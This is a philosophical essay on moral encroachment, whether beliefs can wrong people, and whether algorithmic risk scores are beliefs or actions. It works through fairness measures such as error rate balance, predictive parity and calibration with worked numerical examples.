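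In Basu and Schroeder's main example, you have struggled with alcohol for years but have been sober for eight months. At a reception, someone spills wine on your sleeve, and you go home proud that you didn't drink. Your spouse smells the wine, and you can see in her eyes that she thinks you have relapsed. You would probably feel hurt, even though you can see why she thinks it. Suppose she apologised for not asking first, or for the look on her face, but still believed that you had been drinking. Basu and Schroeder think that this would not satisfy you, and they infer that she should apologise for the belief itself. They make the same point about someone who apologises for crossing the street to avoid a black man but still thinks that he is dangerous.

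The feeling is real, but the failed apology has another explanation. A person who regrets an action but still accepts her reason for it doesn't sound very sorry. We may want her to withdraw the belief because it is false and because it will affect how she treats us in the future. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, a paper aimed partly at Basu and Schroeder, accepts that beliefs seem to wrong people in such examples but argues that we should not conclude that they do.

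A common objection is that we can't choose our beliefs, so we can't wrong people by holding them. Basu and Schroeder reply that we have more control than this suggests. Tobacco companies, for instance, demanded far more evidence that smoking causes cancer than that it doesn't. If people can demand more evidence for an unwelcome conclusion out of self-interest, presumably they can also do so out of concern for the person it is about.

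Basu and Schroeder then argue from doxastic wronging to moral encroachment. If your spouse said she was sorry for her belief but added that it met every epistemic standard except truth, this would hardly be an apology, because meeting all those standards looks like a complete defence. So they conclude that a belief which wrongs someone must also fall short epistemically. Yet the evidence that Franklin was on the staff seems as good as the evidence for many ordinary beliefs. If we required more evidence for all beliefs until this one failed, many beliefs about the weather and the news would fail too. More evidence must therefore be required only where the moral risk is higher. They regard this as compatible with the central idea of *evidentialism*, that a belief is rational when sufficient evidence supports it, because morality affects only how much evidence is sufficient.

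Michael Pace's version makes it clearer how this could work. As Hellman reports it, practical reasons affect whether we should care more about avoiding false beliefs or about gaining true ones. We can express this by applying the threshold formula to belief. If W is how bad it is to believe something false, and M is how bad it is to fail to believe something true, then believing is worth the risk when one's credence is above W / (W + M). If a false belief about tomorrow's weather is four times as bad as a missed truth, the threshold is .8. If a false belief about Franklin is nineteen times as bad, because it also demeans him, the threshold is .95. A credence of .9 would be enough for the belief about the weather but not for the belief about Franklin.

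Fritz and Jackson (2020), in *Belief, credence, and moral encroachment*, point out that the moral stakes can have two sources. According to *moderate* moral encroachment, they come from the believer's actions and options. If a shipbuilder's evidence makes it only 85 percent likely that her ship is seaworthy, it would be wrong for her to send passengers out in it, and this may help explain why she shouldn't believe it is seaworthy. According to *radical* moral encroachment, the stakes can also come from the belief itself, as when it demeans the person it is about. Only the radical view directly contradicts the premise that fairness governs action.

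### Two lessons from one pair of trials

Basu supports encroachment with the same contrast between criminal and civil trials that Hellman uses to separate belief from action. Basu writes that criminal cases need stronger evidence because more is at stake, and that the same goes for believing, because of a man's skin colour, that he is a valet. For Hellman, the stakes change the juror's vote but not her confidence.

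The trials fit Hellman's account better, because a verdict is something a jury does. Sue the juror could vote to acquit John in a criminal trial and later tell a friend that he probably punched Bill, without contradicting herself. The example supports the other lesson only if one already thinks that believing something about a person resembles convicting him, which is what the argument about apologies was supposed to show.

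Basu's other legal example is also hard to explain by the stakes. A bus sideswipes your car at night, and you know only that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses in town. That is enough to meet the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, but a court won't find against the company on the statistic alone. You would have a better chance with an eyewitness, even one who was right less than 80 percent of the time. Basu thinks that a finding based on the statistic would be unfair to the company. But the same money is at stake either way, so the stakes can't explain why the court treats the statistic and the witness differently. The problem seems to be the kind of evidence.

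### Evidentialist objections

Gardiner thinks the examples usually contain ordinary epistemic mistakes, so explaining what is wrong with them does not require moral encroachment. Franklin was eighty years old, wore no uniform, and was busy with his own guests. The woman overlooked all this because she paid too much attention to his race.

In Basu's opening example, a diner takes a black man outside a restaurant for a valet because 90 percent of the valets there are black. The diner may be making another ordinary mistake, confusing the proportion of valets who are black with the proportion of black men outside who are valets. If the restaurant has ten valets, nine of them black, and thirty black men are also waiting for their cars, only 9 of the 39 black men outside are valets, or 23 percent.

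Gardiner adds that statistics rarely justify outright belief, even when nothing moral is at stake. If 95 percent of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one bird has died, you may believe that it was *probably* yellow, but not simply that it was yellow. Now suppose that black and white people were more evenly spread among the club's staff and members, and that the woman had relied on a careless remark that Franklin worked there. Her belief would have been more likely to be false, yet it would seem less offensive. If the problem with her actual belief were that she had too little evidence for such high stakes, weaker evidence should have made the belief more offensive.

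These points weaken the famous cases, but a defender of encroachment can imagine stronger ones. *The wrongs of racist beliefs* (Basu, 2018), which Hellman cites, is about a "supposedly rational racist" who makes none of the usual mistakes. An unjust society may provide good evidence for demeaning beliefs, in which case better reasoning won't get rid of them.

Goodsell and Hawthorne argue that encroachment can't remove conflicts between morality and evidence either. They imagine a club that has never admitted anyone who isn't white. Today its racist owner had a change of heart that nobody could have predicted, and Jacob became its first non-white member. Jerry, who saw the old rule in force yesterday, takes Jacob for one of the staff. He knows the old rule and that Jacob isn't white, and he has excellent reason to think that the owner hasn't changed. None of these beliefs demeans Jacob, and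 together they imply that he is on the staff, so Jerry's conclusion is surely justified. If Franklin's fellow guest wronged him by her belief, Jerry apparently wrongs Jacob by his, and a justified belief can wrong someone after all. If Jerry's belief doesn't wrong Jacob, it is hard to see why the woman's belief wronged Franklin. In either case, Basu and Schroeder lose the harmony between morality and evidence that they wanted.

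Encroachment may also produce strange combinations of beliefs. Gardiner notes that most people have brown eyes, and that racism in the justice system makes brown eyes even more common among prisoners. You therefore have better evidence that a randomly chosen prisoner has brown eyes than that a randomly chosen person does. But imprisonment is a morally sensitive subject, so encroachment might allow the belief about the person and forbid the one about the prisoner. A defender could answer that thinking someone has brown eyes demeans nobody. Gardiner's example of a waiter is harder to answer. The waiter has good evidence that black diners tip less than average. If he believes that each white diner will tip above average but forms no belief about the black diners, he isn't following his evidence, though he may be kind.

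Basu herself raises the objection that encroachment could be unfair. If beliefs about black people need more evidence, people will find it easier to form beliefs about white people, and will have to walk on "epistemic eggshells" around everyone else. She suggests that moral stakes can also reduce the evidence needed, for example when a victim of sexual assault testifies and people tend not to believe such victims. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* likewise considers racial generalisations that high moral stakes seem to make easier to justify. But then we need to know when the stakes raise the standard of evidence and when they lower it, and Basu admits that people might manipulate it. Encroachment also uncomfortably resembles the two standards of proof, one for white defendants and one for black defendants, that Hellman calls plain disparate treatment. The stricter standard would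 protect black people in this case, but the rule would still treat people differently by race.

### Hellman's reply in her footnotes

Hellman knows that some philosophers reject a clean division between belief and action. She cites Basu and Pace in a footnote for the view that moral and practical considerations affect what we should believe. In another footnote, she says that if they are right, this "only strengthens" her claim that error rate balance should take priority over predictive parity. That claim is stronger than those in the rest of her article, where she defends error ratio parity instead.

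She doesn't explain the reply, but she probably means that predictive parity doesn't measure how bad each kind of mistake is, and that if this matters for belief as well as for action, predictive parity leaves out something important even about belief. That would give us still more reason to look at who suffers which errors.

This works fairly well against moderate encroachment but less well against radical encroachment. On the moderate view, a belief is high-stakes only because of what someone might do with it, so fairness still applies first to action, and to belief only through action. If, as the radical view holds, a belief can wrong someone who never suffers from it, then fairness sometimes governs belief directly, and the fact that a measure guides belief is no longer a reason to think the measure has little to do with fairness.

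Encroachment can make predictive accuracy more important. Suppose an official should not believe that a prisoner will reoffend unless she is at least 90 percent confident. In Hellman's invented parole figures, a "high risk" label is right about 75 percent of the time for both races, so the official shouldn't form that belief about anyone based on the label. She can learn this from the positive predictive value but not from the false positive rates.

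Unequal predictive values could also make an official's beliefs unfair. Suppose 100 white and 100 black prisoners receive the label, which is right for 90 percent of the white prisoners and 60 percent of the black ones, and that the threshold for belief is 70 percent confidence. An official who can't see race will be 75 percent confident that each prisoner will reoffend, so she will believe it of all 200. She will be wrong about 10 white prisoners and 40 black ones. If a false belief of this kind wrongs a person, black prisoners suffer four times as many wrongs because the label lacks predictive parity.

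Predictive parity would not be enough to make beliefs fair, however. Suppose the woman at the Cosmos Club was right about nine in ten of the black people she took for staff and nine in ten of the white people. Her guesses would be equally reliable for both races, but Franklin's complaint that she judged him by his race would be just as strong. So Hellman can still say that predictive parity is a poor measure of fairness even if some beliefs are unfair. But she can no longer say so simply because the measure concerns belief, and she would need to look at each case to decide which measure matters more.

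### Whether credences escape

Hellman could keep the division in a narrower form by saying that moral stakes affect only outright belief. The doctor and juror in her examples rely on credences. If Sue's evidence supports a credence of .75, perhaps it can be morally wrong for her to believe outright that John is guilty, even though her credence should stay at .75. She could still compare that credence with the threshold for each kind of trial, and her decision would not depend on outright belief.

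Most of the philosophers on the other side would grant Hellman this point. Fritz and Jackson report that defenders of radical encroachment, including Basu, Pace and Schroeder, all reject it for credences. One of Schroeder's reasons is that someone whose credences changed with the moral stakes might accept a series of bets certain to lose her money.

But Fritz and Jackson argue that this position is unstable, because the arguments about belief apply equally well to high credences. If your spouse says she is 90 percent sure you have been drinking again, though she doesn't *believe* it, this is hardly less hurtful than if she did. The woman at the club could hardly excuse herself by saying she was only very confident.

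Some explanations of how beliefs wrong people make the problem worse. In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Marušić and White (2018) draw on P. F. Strawson's contrast between relating to someone as a person and regarding them as an object to manage or predict. According to Fritz and Jackson, Marušić and White illustrate the detached attitude with a forecast that someone has a 60 percent chance of doing what they say they will. If detachment wrongs people, a credence is at least as suspect as a belief. Fritz and Jackson conclude that radical encroachment applies to both or to neither, and they lean towards neither.

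*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) defends the difference by arguing that forming a belief closes an inquiry while changing one's credence does not, and that belief has a special connection with blame. This fits the marriage example well, since a spouse who is only 90 percent sure can still ask what happened. It fits the club example less well, because a guest who wants her coat would not have inquired into Franklin's career anyway. *Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* locates the moral failure in the decision not to suspend judgment, so that belief itself is subject only to epistemic norms. Hellman might welcome this, since deciding to make up one's mind is something a person does, but she would then have to count some mental decisions among the actions that fairness governs.

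Sarah Moss, whose definition of credence Hellman uses, resists the escape more directly. In a passage that Goodsell and Hawthorne quote, Moss uses "opinions" for both credences and full beliefs, and defines racial profiling as forming opinions about a person from statistics about their racial group. By this definition, a guest who thinks only that Franklin is *probably* on the staff is profiling him. Gardiner explains that, for Moss, this guest violates a moral demand to keep in mind that a person may differ from others in the group.

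However, Fritz and Jackson point out that Moss's claim concerns knowledge rather than rational credence. The guest's credence of .9 might be rational and still not amount to knowledge that Franklin is probably on the staff, because she has ignored the possibility that he is an exception. Hellman can accept this as long as she claims only that evidence settles how confident to be. She once writes that a less accurate test compromises our knowledge, but immediately corrects this to say that we lose confidence. Hellman would still face a problem if people ought to act only on what they know, because moral considerations would then affect which probabilities Sue could use, before she compared any of them with a threshold.

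Goodsell and Hawthorne also think that encroachment must reach credences if it exists at all, but they argue that it cannot reach them. In their example, Victor is visiting a company where he wants to impress the managers. He knows that 10 of its 1,000 women are in management. He hears a woman called Joan outside the door and relaxes, because he thinks she is very unlikely to be a manager. Suppose morality required him to raise his credence that she is one from .01 to .3. By the laws of probability, his credences about the 1,000 women must add up to 10, the number he knows to be managers. Those about the other 999 must then add up to 9.7, which puts their average slightly below .01. If he did the same for 30 women he overheard, his credences about the remaining 970 would have to add up to 1, or about .001 each. He can be more generous to some women only by being less generous to others, and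 this is itself unfair.

Someone might reply that Victor's credences need not obey the laws of probability. Goodsell and Hawthorne answer with a series of choices that amount to bets. Suppose he can bet $1 on each of 1,000 women and receive $99 for each one who is a manager. If he takes all the bets, he pays $1,000 and gets back $990. A sensible person would therefore refuse at least some of them, and so would treat those women as having about a one in a hundred chance of being managers, whatever he said his credences were.

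Zoë Johnson King and Boris Babic, who accept encroachment on credences, reply that people hardly ever have to match their credences to known population figures. Usually we have seen only a sample and must judge how far to trust it. Goodsell and Hawthorne therefore imagine that Victor doesn't know the total but picks 300 of the 1,000 names at random and learns that none of them is a manager. If 100 of the women were managers, the chance of picking none of them would be about 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. To keep thinking that many of the women were managers, he would have to suspect that something had rigged his choice of names, which Goodsell and Hawthorne compare to believing in a conspiracy.

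Their argument doesn't affect Moss's claim about knowledge, but it is a strong reason to think that moral stakes don't change how confident Victor should be. He can still treat Joan well, for example by being as courteous to her as he would be to a manager. He owes her that courtesy whatever her job is.

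## Whether a risk score is a belief or an action

Hellman classes risk scores with beliefs rather than actions, because a score indicates how confident a decision-maker should be but leaves open what to do. Yet people sell scores, file them and sort others by them, which nobody can do with Victor's credence about Joan because it is a state of his own mind. In the 1950s, philosophers of science debated the similar question of whether a scientist's results already include a judgment about which mistakes would be worst.

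### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make moral judgments to do their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide whether it is probable enough to accept. How sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but we would accept less certainty that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before concluding that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

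In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require such judgments, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it .999 probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether that is high enough depends on who will receive the vaccine, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. To use invented thresholds, a doctor might need a probability of .9999 before vaccinating children, while a vet might need only .99 before vaccinating pet monkeys. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, the doctor may use a batch she should refuse, but if the scientist rejects it, the vet may throw away a batch he should use. Jeffrey would have the scientist give both of them the probability and let each weigh the consequences of a mistake.

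Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of .999 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is .999, and so must still judge how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that his view faced serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations without giving their probabilities. He thought these problems might be fatal to his own view without making Rudner's defensible.

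Jeffrey's proposal fits risk scores better than it fits physics, because software can easily assign a probability to each person. But we still have to determine which probability the evidence supports. Hu raised this problem about Emily, whose risk seems to depend on which of her many groups we use to estimate it.

### Where the costs of error enter

Developers begin by choosing what to predict. A court might care about violent crime, missed hearings or any new arrest, and developers must judge which of these is bad enough to be worth predicting. Rudner's opponents called the choice of a research problem "extra-scientific", and Rudner did not base his argument on it. Hellman could likewise say that choosing a question is an action, but that evidence alone should determine the answer.

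Developers then fit a model, usually by making its total error on past cases as small as possible. Costs can enter here without anyone noticing. With squared error, the best single score for a group is the share f that reoffends, just as it was for the doctor's credence. Now suppose the developers think it worse to underestimate people who reoffend, and count those errors w times. The best score becomes:

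x = wf / (wf + 1 − f)

If 30 percent of the group reoffend and w is 3, the score is 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56. A judge who reads this score as a probability will be far too confident that these people will reoffend. Developers who want the score to guide belief should therefore weigh errors only after computing the score.

Developers still have to decide how much effort to spend on each group. According to *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), a model that is too simple may fit a minority poorly if the data about them differ substantially from the data about the majority. Developers can respond by oversampling, which gives minority cases a larger share of the training data so that errors about them count for more. This may improve predictions about the minority, but it can also have unwanted side effects.

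Accuracy also doesn't always determine which model to use. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites recent computer science research that found that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models. Two of them might give the same defendant scores of .4 and .6. Someone forming a belief could consider both, but a company has to decide what to release. It might choose the model whose mistakes do less harm to black defendants, without reducing overall accuracy.

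The probability a finished model produces need not depend on the consequences of error, as long as nobody weighted the errors during fitting. A judge and a charity can both receive a score of .3 and apply their own thresholds. Rudner's reply still has some force, because someone has to decide that the tool is reliable enough to release, and should demand more testing for a tool that courts will use than for one that recommends films. But that decision affects when a score is published, without changing which probability the evidence supports.

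A label such as "high risk" differs because it already contains a threshold. The table applies the threshold formula, with invented costs, to a defendant with a .3 chance of reoffending.

| What officials would do | Cost of doing it needlessly | Cost of wrongly not doing it | Threshold | Label for a risk of .3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain him before trial | 1 | 1 | .5 | Low risk |
| Offer him job training | 1 | 4 | .2 | High risk |
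| Phone him to offer advice | 1 | 99 | .01 | High risk |

If the developer reports only "low risk", an official who would have offered training doesn't learn that the defendant is above her threshold for offering it. Using the most demanding standard for every purpose would not help because, as Jeffrey pointed out, it gives the wrong answer wherever less is at stake.

This complicates the way Hellman sorts the two statistical measures. Error rates seem to belong with action, because there are no false positives until someone sets a cut-off between positive and negative. But positive predictive value depends on the same cut-off. If developers lower the cut-off for "high risk", they will usually add people who are less likely to reoffend, and the label becomes less reliable. So predictive parity does help a judge decide what to believe when she sees the label, but the label already reflects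 someone's view of how bad each kind of error would be. Calibration of probability scores is a better example of a measure that concerns only belief.

A label can also affect many decisions at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument about this by Hellman and Kathleen Creel. Suppose several borrowers named Jamila happened to default in a bank's training data, so the bank's tool rejects a new Jamila who would have repaid. Creel and Hellman don't think this arbitrariness is morally troubling in itself, but it becomes troubling if every lender uses the same tool, because then she cannot borrow from anyone. For them, the possible unfairness is her exclusion, which fits Hellman's view that an inaccurate prediction is not by itself unfair treatment.

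When officials make a decision, they have to weigh the possible harms, and they may do so unequally even if the score has no flaws. The same entry reports Albright's finding that judges who could depart from bail recommendations based on risk scores were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation on black defendants than on white ones. We would not discover this by examining the accuracy of the scores.

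### Beigang's two stages

In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (2022), the philosopher Fabian Beigang also separates predictions from decisions, but he thinks each can be unfair in its own way. He divides an algorithmic system into a predictive model, which turns information about a person into a probability, and a decision function, which turns the probability into an action.

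His example is a bank that estimates the chance of default from income and late payments. Alice earns $35,000 a year and has never paid late. The model estimates her probability of default as 1/(1 + e<sup>1.75</sup>), or .148. The bank lends to anyone below .3, so Alice gets the loan. By the threshold formula, a cut-off of .3 is right for a bank that considers a default 7/3 times as bad as turning away a customer who would have repaid. Someone could reject that ratio and still accept the estimate of .148.

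Beigang argues that predictions and decisions have different aims. Only predictions can be assessed for accuracy, and only decisions for how much good we should expect from them. He thinks their moral standards differ too. Predictions should not be biased against a protected group, while decisions should distribute benefits and burdens according to whichever principle of justice applies.

To find out whether unfairness comes from the predictions or the decision rule, Beigang asks what would happen if the predictions were perfect. In one invented case, a system predicts crime from people's neighbourhoods and recommends extra monitoring for anyone whose predicted risk is above .7. Half of the white people and half of the non-white people go on to offend. Among those who do not, the average predicted risk is .2 for white people and .5 for non-white people. With perfect predictions, the system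 would monitor all the offenders and nobody else. On Beigang's assumption that monitoring should depend on criminal behaviour, the decision rule is fair and the unfairness comes from the predictions.

In another case, a university admits applicants who are likely to get good grades. The predictions are equally good for applicants with and without dyslexia, but the university admits a quarter of those with dyslexia and half of the others. If we think dyslexia should not affect anyone's chances, better predictions won't help. The university would have to change its rule, for example by using a different cut-off for applicants with dyslexia.

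Beigang treats the choice of what to predict as part of the decision. Suppose new employees are more profitable if a parent already works for the company, because they find their way around faster. Suppose also that few non-Christian applicants have a parent there. An employer who hires by predicted profit may have accurate beliefs about every applicant and still deny non-Christians equal opportunity. The employer's mistake is basing the decision on profitability.

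Hellman could accept most of this. But she concludes from the difference between belief and action that accuracy is a poor measure of fairness, whereas Beigang gives predictions their own fairness standard. He also treats equal error rates as a matter of prediction, since only a prediction can be true or false. She connects them with action because they may show how someone balanced false positives against false negatives.

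Each seems right about a different statistic. If the bank lowers its cut-off from .3 to .2, the share of good customers it turns away may rise although no one's predicted risk has changed, so this error rate depends partly on the decision rule. The average scores in Beigang's monitoring case don't depend on any cut-off, but they can differ between groups without any error in the predictions. The official with groups A and B, for example, gave everyone their true risk, either .8 or .2. Among people who would not reoffend, her scores average .32 in group A and about .24 in group B, so they are biased by the test Beigang uses in his example.

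Beigang doesn't insist on that test, and he mentions calibration by group as another possible test of bias. If we chose calibration, a measure that Hellman assigns to belief would become a standard of fairness for predictions. She could reply that bias is simply a failure to follow the evidence. In one of Beigang's cases, an employer thinks women are incapable of hard work but hires a woman anyway because she is so much better qualified than the male applicant. The employer's belief is plainly defective. Asking whether it was also unfair to her, even though she got the job, returns us to the question of whether beliefs can wrong people.

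Some argue that making a prediction is itself a decision. Beigang replies that we do not choose our beliefs and that forming a belief does not distribute goods. The point about choice applies less well to software, because developers choose the model and often the threshold. The point about goods is more convincing, but it is weaker when a score can itself be a burden, as a bad credit score can.

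### Hedden on where the unfairness lies

Hedden considers the objection to his coin example that an algorithm cannot be unfair if nobody acts on its predictions, so fairness requires equal error rates only once the predictions are used in decisions. He thinks it more natural to conclude that any unfairness is in the decisions. The predictions are the same as before, so if they were fair when nobody used them, they are still fair.

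Hellman can use this argument too. If a list of scores locked in a drawer is unfair to nobody, taking it out does not make the scores unfair, and any new complaint must concern what someone does with them. But she and Hedden disagree about whether unused scores can be unfair, and the argument doesn't settle that.

Hedden compares prediction to traffic policy. Charging people to drive at rush hour reduces congestion, but the charge takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. A city could exempt poor drivers, but Hedden thinks it would do better to charge everyone and cut taxes for people on low incomes. In the same way, he says, we can aim for fair and accurate predictions and correct injustice elsewhere, for instance by changing how officials respond to a score.

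The people who build an algorithm often can't make those other changes. A company that sells a risk tool to police departments can advise them on how to use it but can't make them follow the advice, and some reforms have little chance of becoming law. Hedden accepts that this is sometimes a good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm that is fair in itself. So developers may have to take unfairness into account even if it lies only in decisions.

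### Lazar and Stone on predictive justice

Lazar and Stone object to a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group when its developers could reasonably improve it. They count an improvement as reasonable unless it causes a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged groups. They call this standard *predictive justice* and think it is separate from the standards for decisions. Lazar sets out their argument in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), a handout for a talk about their paper.

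One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras. Suppose the software judges 95 percent of lighter-skinned students and 80 percent of darker-skinned students correctly, and that more varied training images would make these figures 94 and 90. The existing version violates the principle, since darker-skinned students would gain ten points and lighter-skinned students would lose only one. If the only alternative scored 70 and 82, the loss would probably be disproportionate, and the developers could keep the existing version. The principle doesn't include an exact threshold for when a loss becomes disproportionate.

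Lazar and Stone give backward-looking and forward-looking reasons for the principle. Developers should help to remedy past injustice, which often explains why sensors, censuses and medical research work better for people who are better off. They should also avoid supporting a culture that treats advantaged people as the normal case. The injustice is more serious when the gap in performance has a more objectionable cause and when the organisation endorsing the model is more powerful. It is less serious when the gap has an innocent statistical cause, such as one group having more borderline cases.

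This is how they answer Hedden's coin example. They agree that its algorithm is not unjust, since the difference between the rooms has an innocent explanation, nobody has oppressed either room and nothing is at stake. But they think it starts to look less fair if people play repeatedly for real benefits and burdens, and even less fair against a background of injustice. Hedden thinks that adding payoffs would leave the algorithm just as fair. His view seems stronger as long as only the payoffs change, because everyone still gets the best possible prediction. A history of injustice is harder to dismiss, since it may explain why the predictions about one group are poor.

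Lazar and Stone also give reasons not to judge a model simply by the decisions it leads to. If a court justifies detaining someone by citing a model's prediction, but trusts the model because it leads to the right detentions, the justification is circular. They also worry that engineers could adjust predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society without any democratic process. They suggest testing a model's performance across a range of reasonable thresholds and leaving the choice among them to people with the authority to make it.

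Hellman could reply that whether a gap is avoidable depends on what someone could have done, such as collecting more images, and that releasing software with such a gap is an action. She could therefore agree that the developers acted unfairly without saying that the predictions were unfair. But the complaint against the developers is that their product is less accurate for one group than it should be, so a comparison of accuracy is directly relevant to whether they acted fairly. Her division would then show that the unfairness lies in conduct, but not that accuracy is the wrong thing to measure.

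### When a high score brings help

Mayson's proposal that courts respond to high scores with help instead of jail favours Hellman's division between belief and action. The scores and their errors would stay the same, so if the unfairness disappeared, it must have come from the detention.

The people whom the tool misses would then have the better complaint. COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of black ones, so if officials offered help only at scores of 5 or above, white defendants who needed it would miss out more often. Officials should probably use a lower cut-off in any case, because a needless offer of help does little harm. As with Jeffrey's vaccine, a label that suits one purpose is likely to be wrong for another.

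The example is less effective against Lazar and Stone. If a model can hardly tell which black prisoners need help, the help will often go to the wrong people, and black prisoners have a complaint even though nobody is detained. A "high risk" label may also damage someone's reputation, whatever officials meant by it. Hedden warns that accurate predictions can strengthen stereotypes about a group, and that explaining the social causes of the higher scores may not fully prevent this.

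Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, connect the use of a prediction with the source of its evidence. They compare two systems that send police to the same neighbourhoods. One uses records of past crime, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to respond to crimes as they happen. They think the system based on records raises a greater worry about fairness. They also think Lazar and Stone's principle cannot explain why, because both systems operate in the same unjust society.

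Loi and colleagues propose asking whether the evidence would still be informative if the injustice had never happened. A recording of an assault would still be informative. Records of where crime occurred would often lose much of their value, because segregation and lack of investment help to explain why crime is concentrated in certain places. An exception is a district full of bars, where we would expect more crime even in a just city. If the evidence fails this test, Loi and colleagues ask for greater caution in using it to punish or restrict people. The history of the records thus limits what the police may do with them, but Loi and colleagues don't conclude that the police should disbelieve them. This is close to Hellman's division between belief and action.

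### Scores that change what they predict

A risk score can affect whether someone reoffends, whereas the doctor's opinion about the bat has no effect on whether the baby has rabies. *Making a Murderer* describes how risk tools influence the type and severity of people's sentences, and how those sentences influence whether people commit crimes later.

Suppose a court detains anyone who scores above .5. If it releases Dan, he has a .3 chance of reoffending. If it detains him, he loses his job and has a .6 chance of reoffending once he is out. Either score would be accurate, because a score of .3 would lead to his release and a score of .6 to his detention. Evidence can settle how likely he is to reoffend in each case but not which score to give him, so whoever chooses the score is partly choosing what will happen to him.

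Checking the records might not reveal the problem. If the tool gives a score of .6 to many people like Dan and 60 percent of them reoffend, it will look well calibrated, even though most of them would not have reoffended if the court had released them. *Making a Murderer* warns that such harmful effects can go unnoticed when researchers validate a tool using observational data. Conversely, if people who score .6 receive support that cuts their reoffending to 20 percent, the tool will seem to have overestimated their risk. If only one group receives the support, the scores will no longer be calibrated across groups, even if the original estimates were right.

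Hellman can restore the division between belief and action by asking for two probabilities instead of one. The tool could report that Dan's risk is .3 if the court releases him and .6 if it detains him. Both are claims about what the evidence supports, and the judge can weigh the harms. This is Jeffrey's advice again, but it requires knowing what detention causes, which is harder to learn from court records than a simple reoffending rate.

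People may also change their behaviour because they know how an algorithm will treat them. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, study cases in which people choose how to behave and an algorithm then judges them from imperfect signs of what they did. Patty and Penn argue that error rate balance gives members of both groups the same incentives.

Suppose tax software flags 80 percent of the cheats and 10 percent of the honest people in one group. Cheating then raises a person's chance of being flagged by 70 percentage points. If the software flags 60 percent of cheats and 30 percent of honest people in another group, cheating raises the chance by only 30 points, so members of that group gain less by being honest. This increase equals (1 − false negative rate) − false positive rate. Equal error rates make it the same for both groups, but unequal rates can too. For example,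 flagging 90 percent of cheats and 20 percent of honest people in the second group would also give an increase of 70 points.

Patty and Penn connect both disputed measures to what people would want for themselves. If members of both groups have the same preferences and the algorithm gives yes-or-no decisions, error rate balance corresponds to nobody wishing, before the algorithm judges them, that they belonged to the other group, and predictive parity corresponds to nobody wishing this afterwards. So people may care about predictive parity for their own sake, not just because it helps officials know what to believe. Someone flagged as a cheat has reason to mind if the same flag would count for less against a member of the other group.

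Patty and Penn also report a model by Jung and colleagues in which an algorithm designed to minimise crime will typically have equal error rates. An agency could therefore balance the rates to deter people, without considering fairness. It would then be using the algorithm to influence behaviour as well as to predict it. It could not work out how many people in each group will cheat without first deciding whom to flag.

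## Whether the distinction removes the conflict between accuracy and fairness

Suppose Hellman is right that evidence settles what to believe, that fairness governs what people do, and that a risk score belongs on the side of belief. It would be natural to conclude that accuracy and fairness do not conflict after all. But this could mean several things:

- The two norms do not contradict each other, so nobody has to break one in order to obey the other.
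- They do not compete for the same object, because accuracy is a standard for scores and fairness is a standard for decisions.
- A decision-maker can satisfy both at no cost to anything else that matters.

Hellman's distinction is a good reason to think that accuracy and fairness do not contradict each other, since one is a norm of belief and the other a norm of action, but satisfying both may still require sacrifices.

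### The price of equal error rates

The official with groups A and B has a calibrated score of .8 or .2 for everyone and detains only those who score .8. Her false positive rate is .20 in group A but .06 in group B, where fewer people are at high risk. Suppose she decides that fairness requires equal false positive rates. She leaves the scores unchanged but also detains 12 of the 80 low-risk people in group B, choosing them by lot because her evidence about all 80 is the same. The table gives the average result.

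| Group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in detention | 20 | 32 |
| False positives | 4 | 13.6 |
| False negatives | 16 | 13.6 |
| False positive rate | 4/68 = .06 | 13.6/68 = .20 |
| False negative rate | 16/32 = .50 | 13.6/32 = .425 |
| Total errors | 20 | 27.2 |

Detaining someone whose risk is .2 raises the chance of a mistake from .2 to .8. The 12 detentions therefore add an average of .6 errors each, or 7.2 in all.

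The official's beliefs are as accurate as before. She is 20 percent confident that each of the 12 would reoffend, and she detains them anyway, much as Leslie's doctor thought the baby was healthy and still recommended the shots. But the doctor acted because missing a case of rabies would be much worse than giving needless shots. The official thinks her two kinds of error are equally bad, so by her own standard she ought to release all 12. Even with belief separated from action, she still has to choose between two aims of action, equalising the false positive rates and avoiding harmful mistakes.

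She could instead leave group B alone and lower group A's rate to .06, but she would have to release about 35 of the 50 high-risk people. About 28 of those released would reoffend, for a net increase of about 21 errors.

The false negative rates also still differ. The way to equalise both rates that adds the fewest errors is to release about 16 high-risk people from group A and detain six or seven low-risk people from group B. The false positive rate is then about .14 in each group and the false negative rate about .46, but total errors across the groups rise from 40 to about 54.

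This shows how much Hellman's distinction achieves. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that one set of scores can rarely be both calibrated and balanced, but here the scores are calibrated and the decisions are balanced. The conflict reappears only if someone treats detention as a prediction that the person will reoffend, because that prediction would be right for about 80 percent of the people detained from group A but 65 percent of those from group B.

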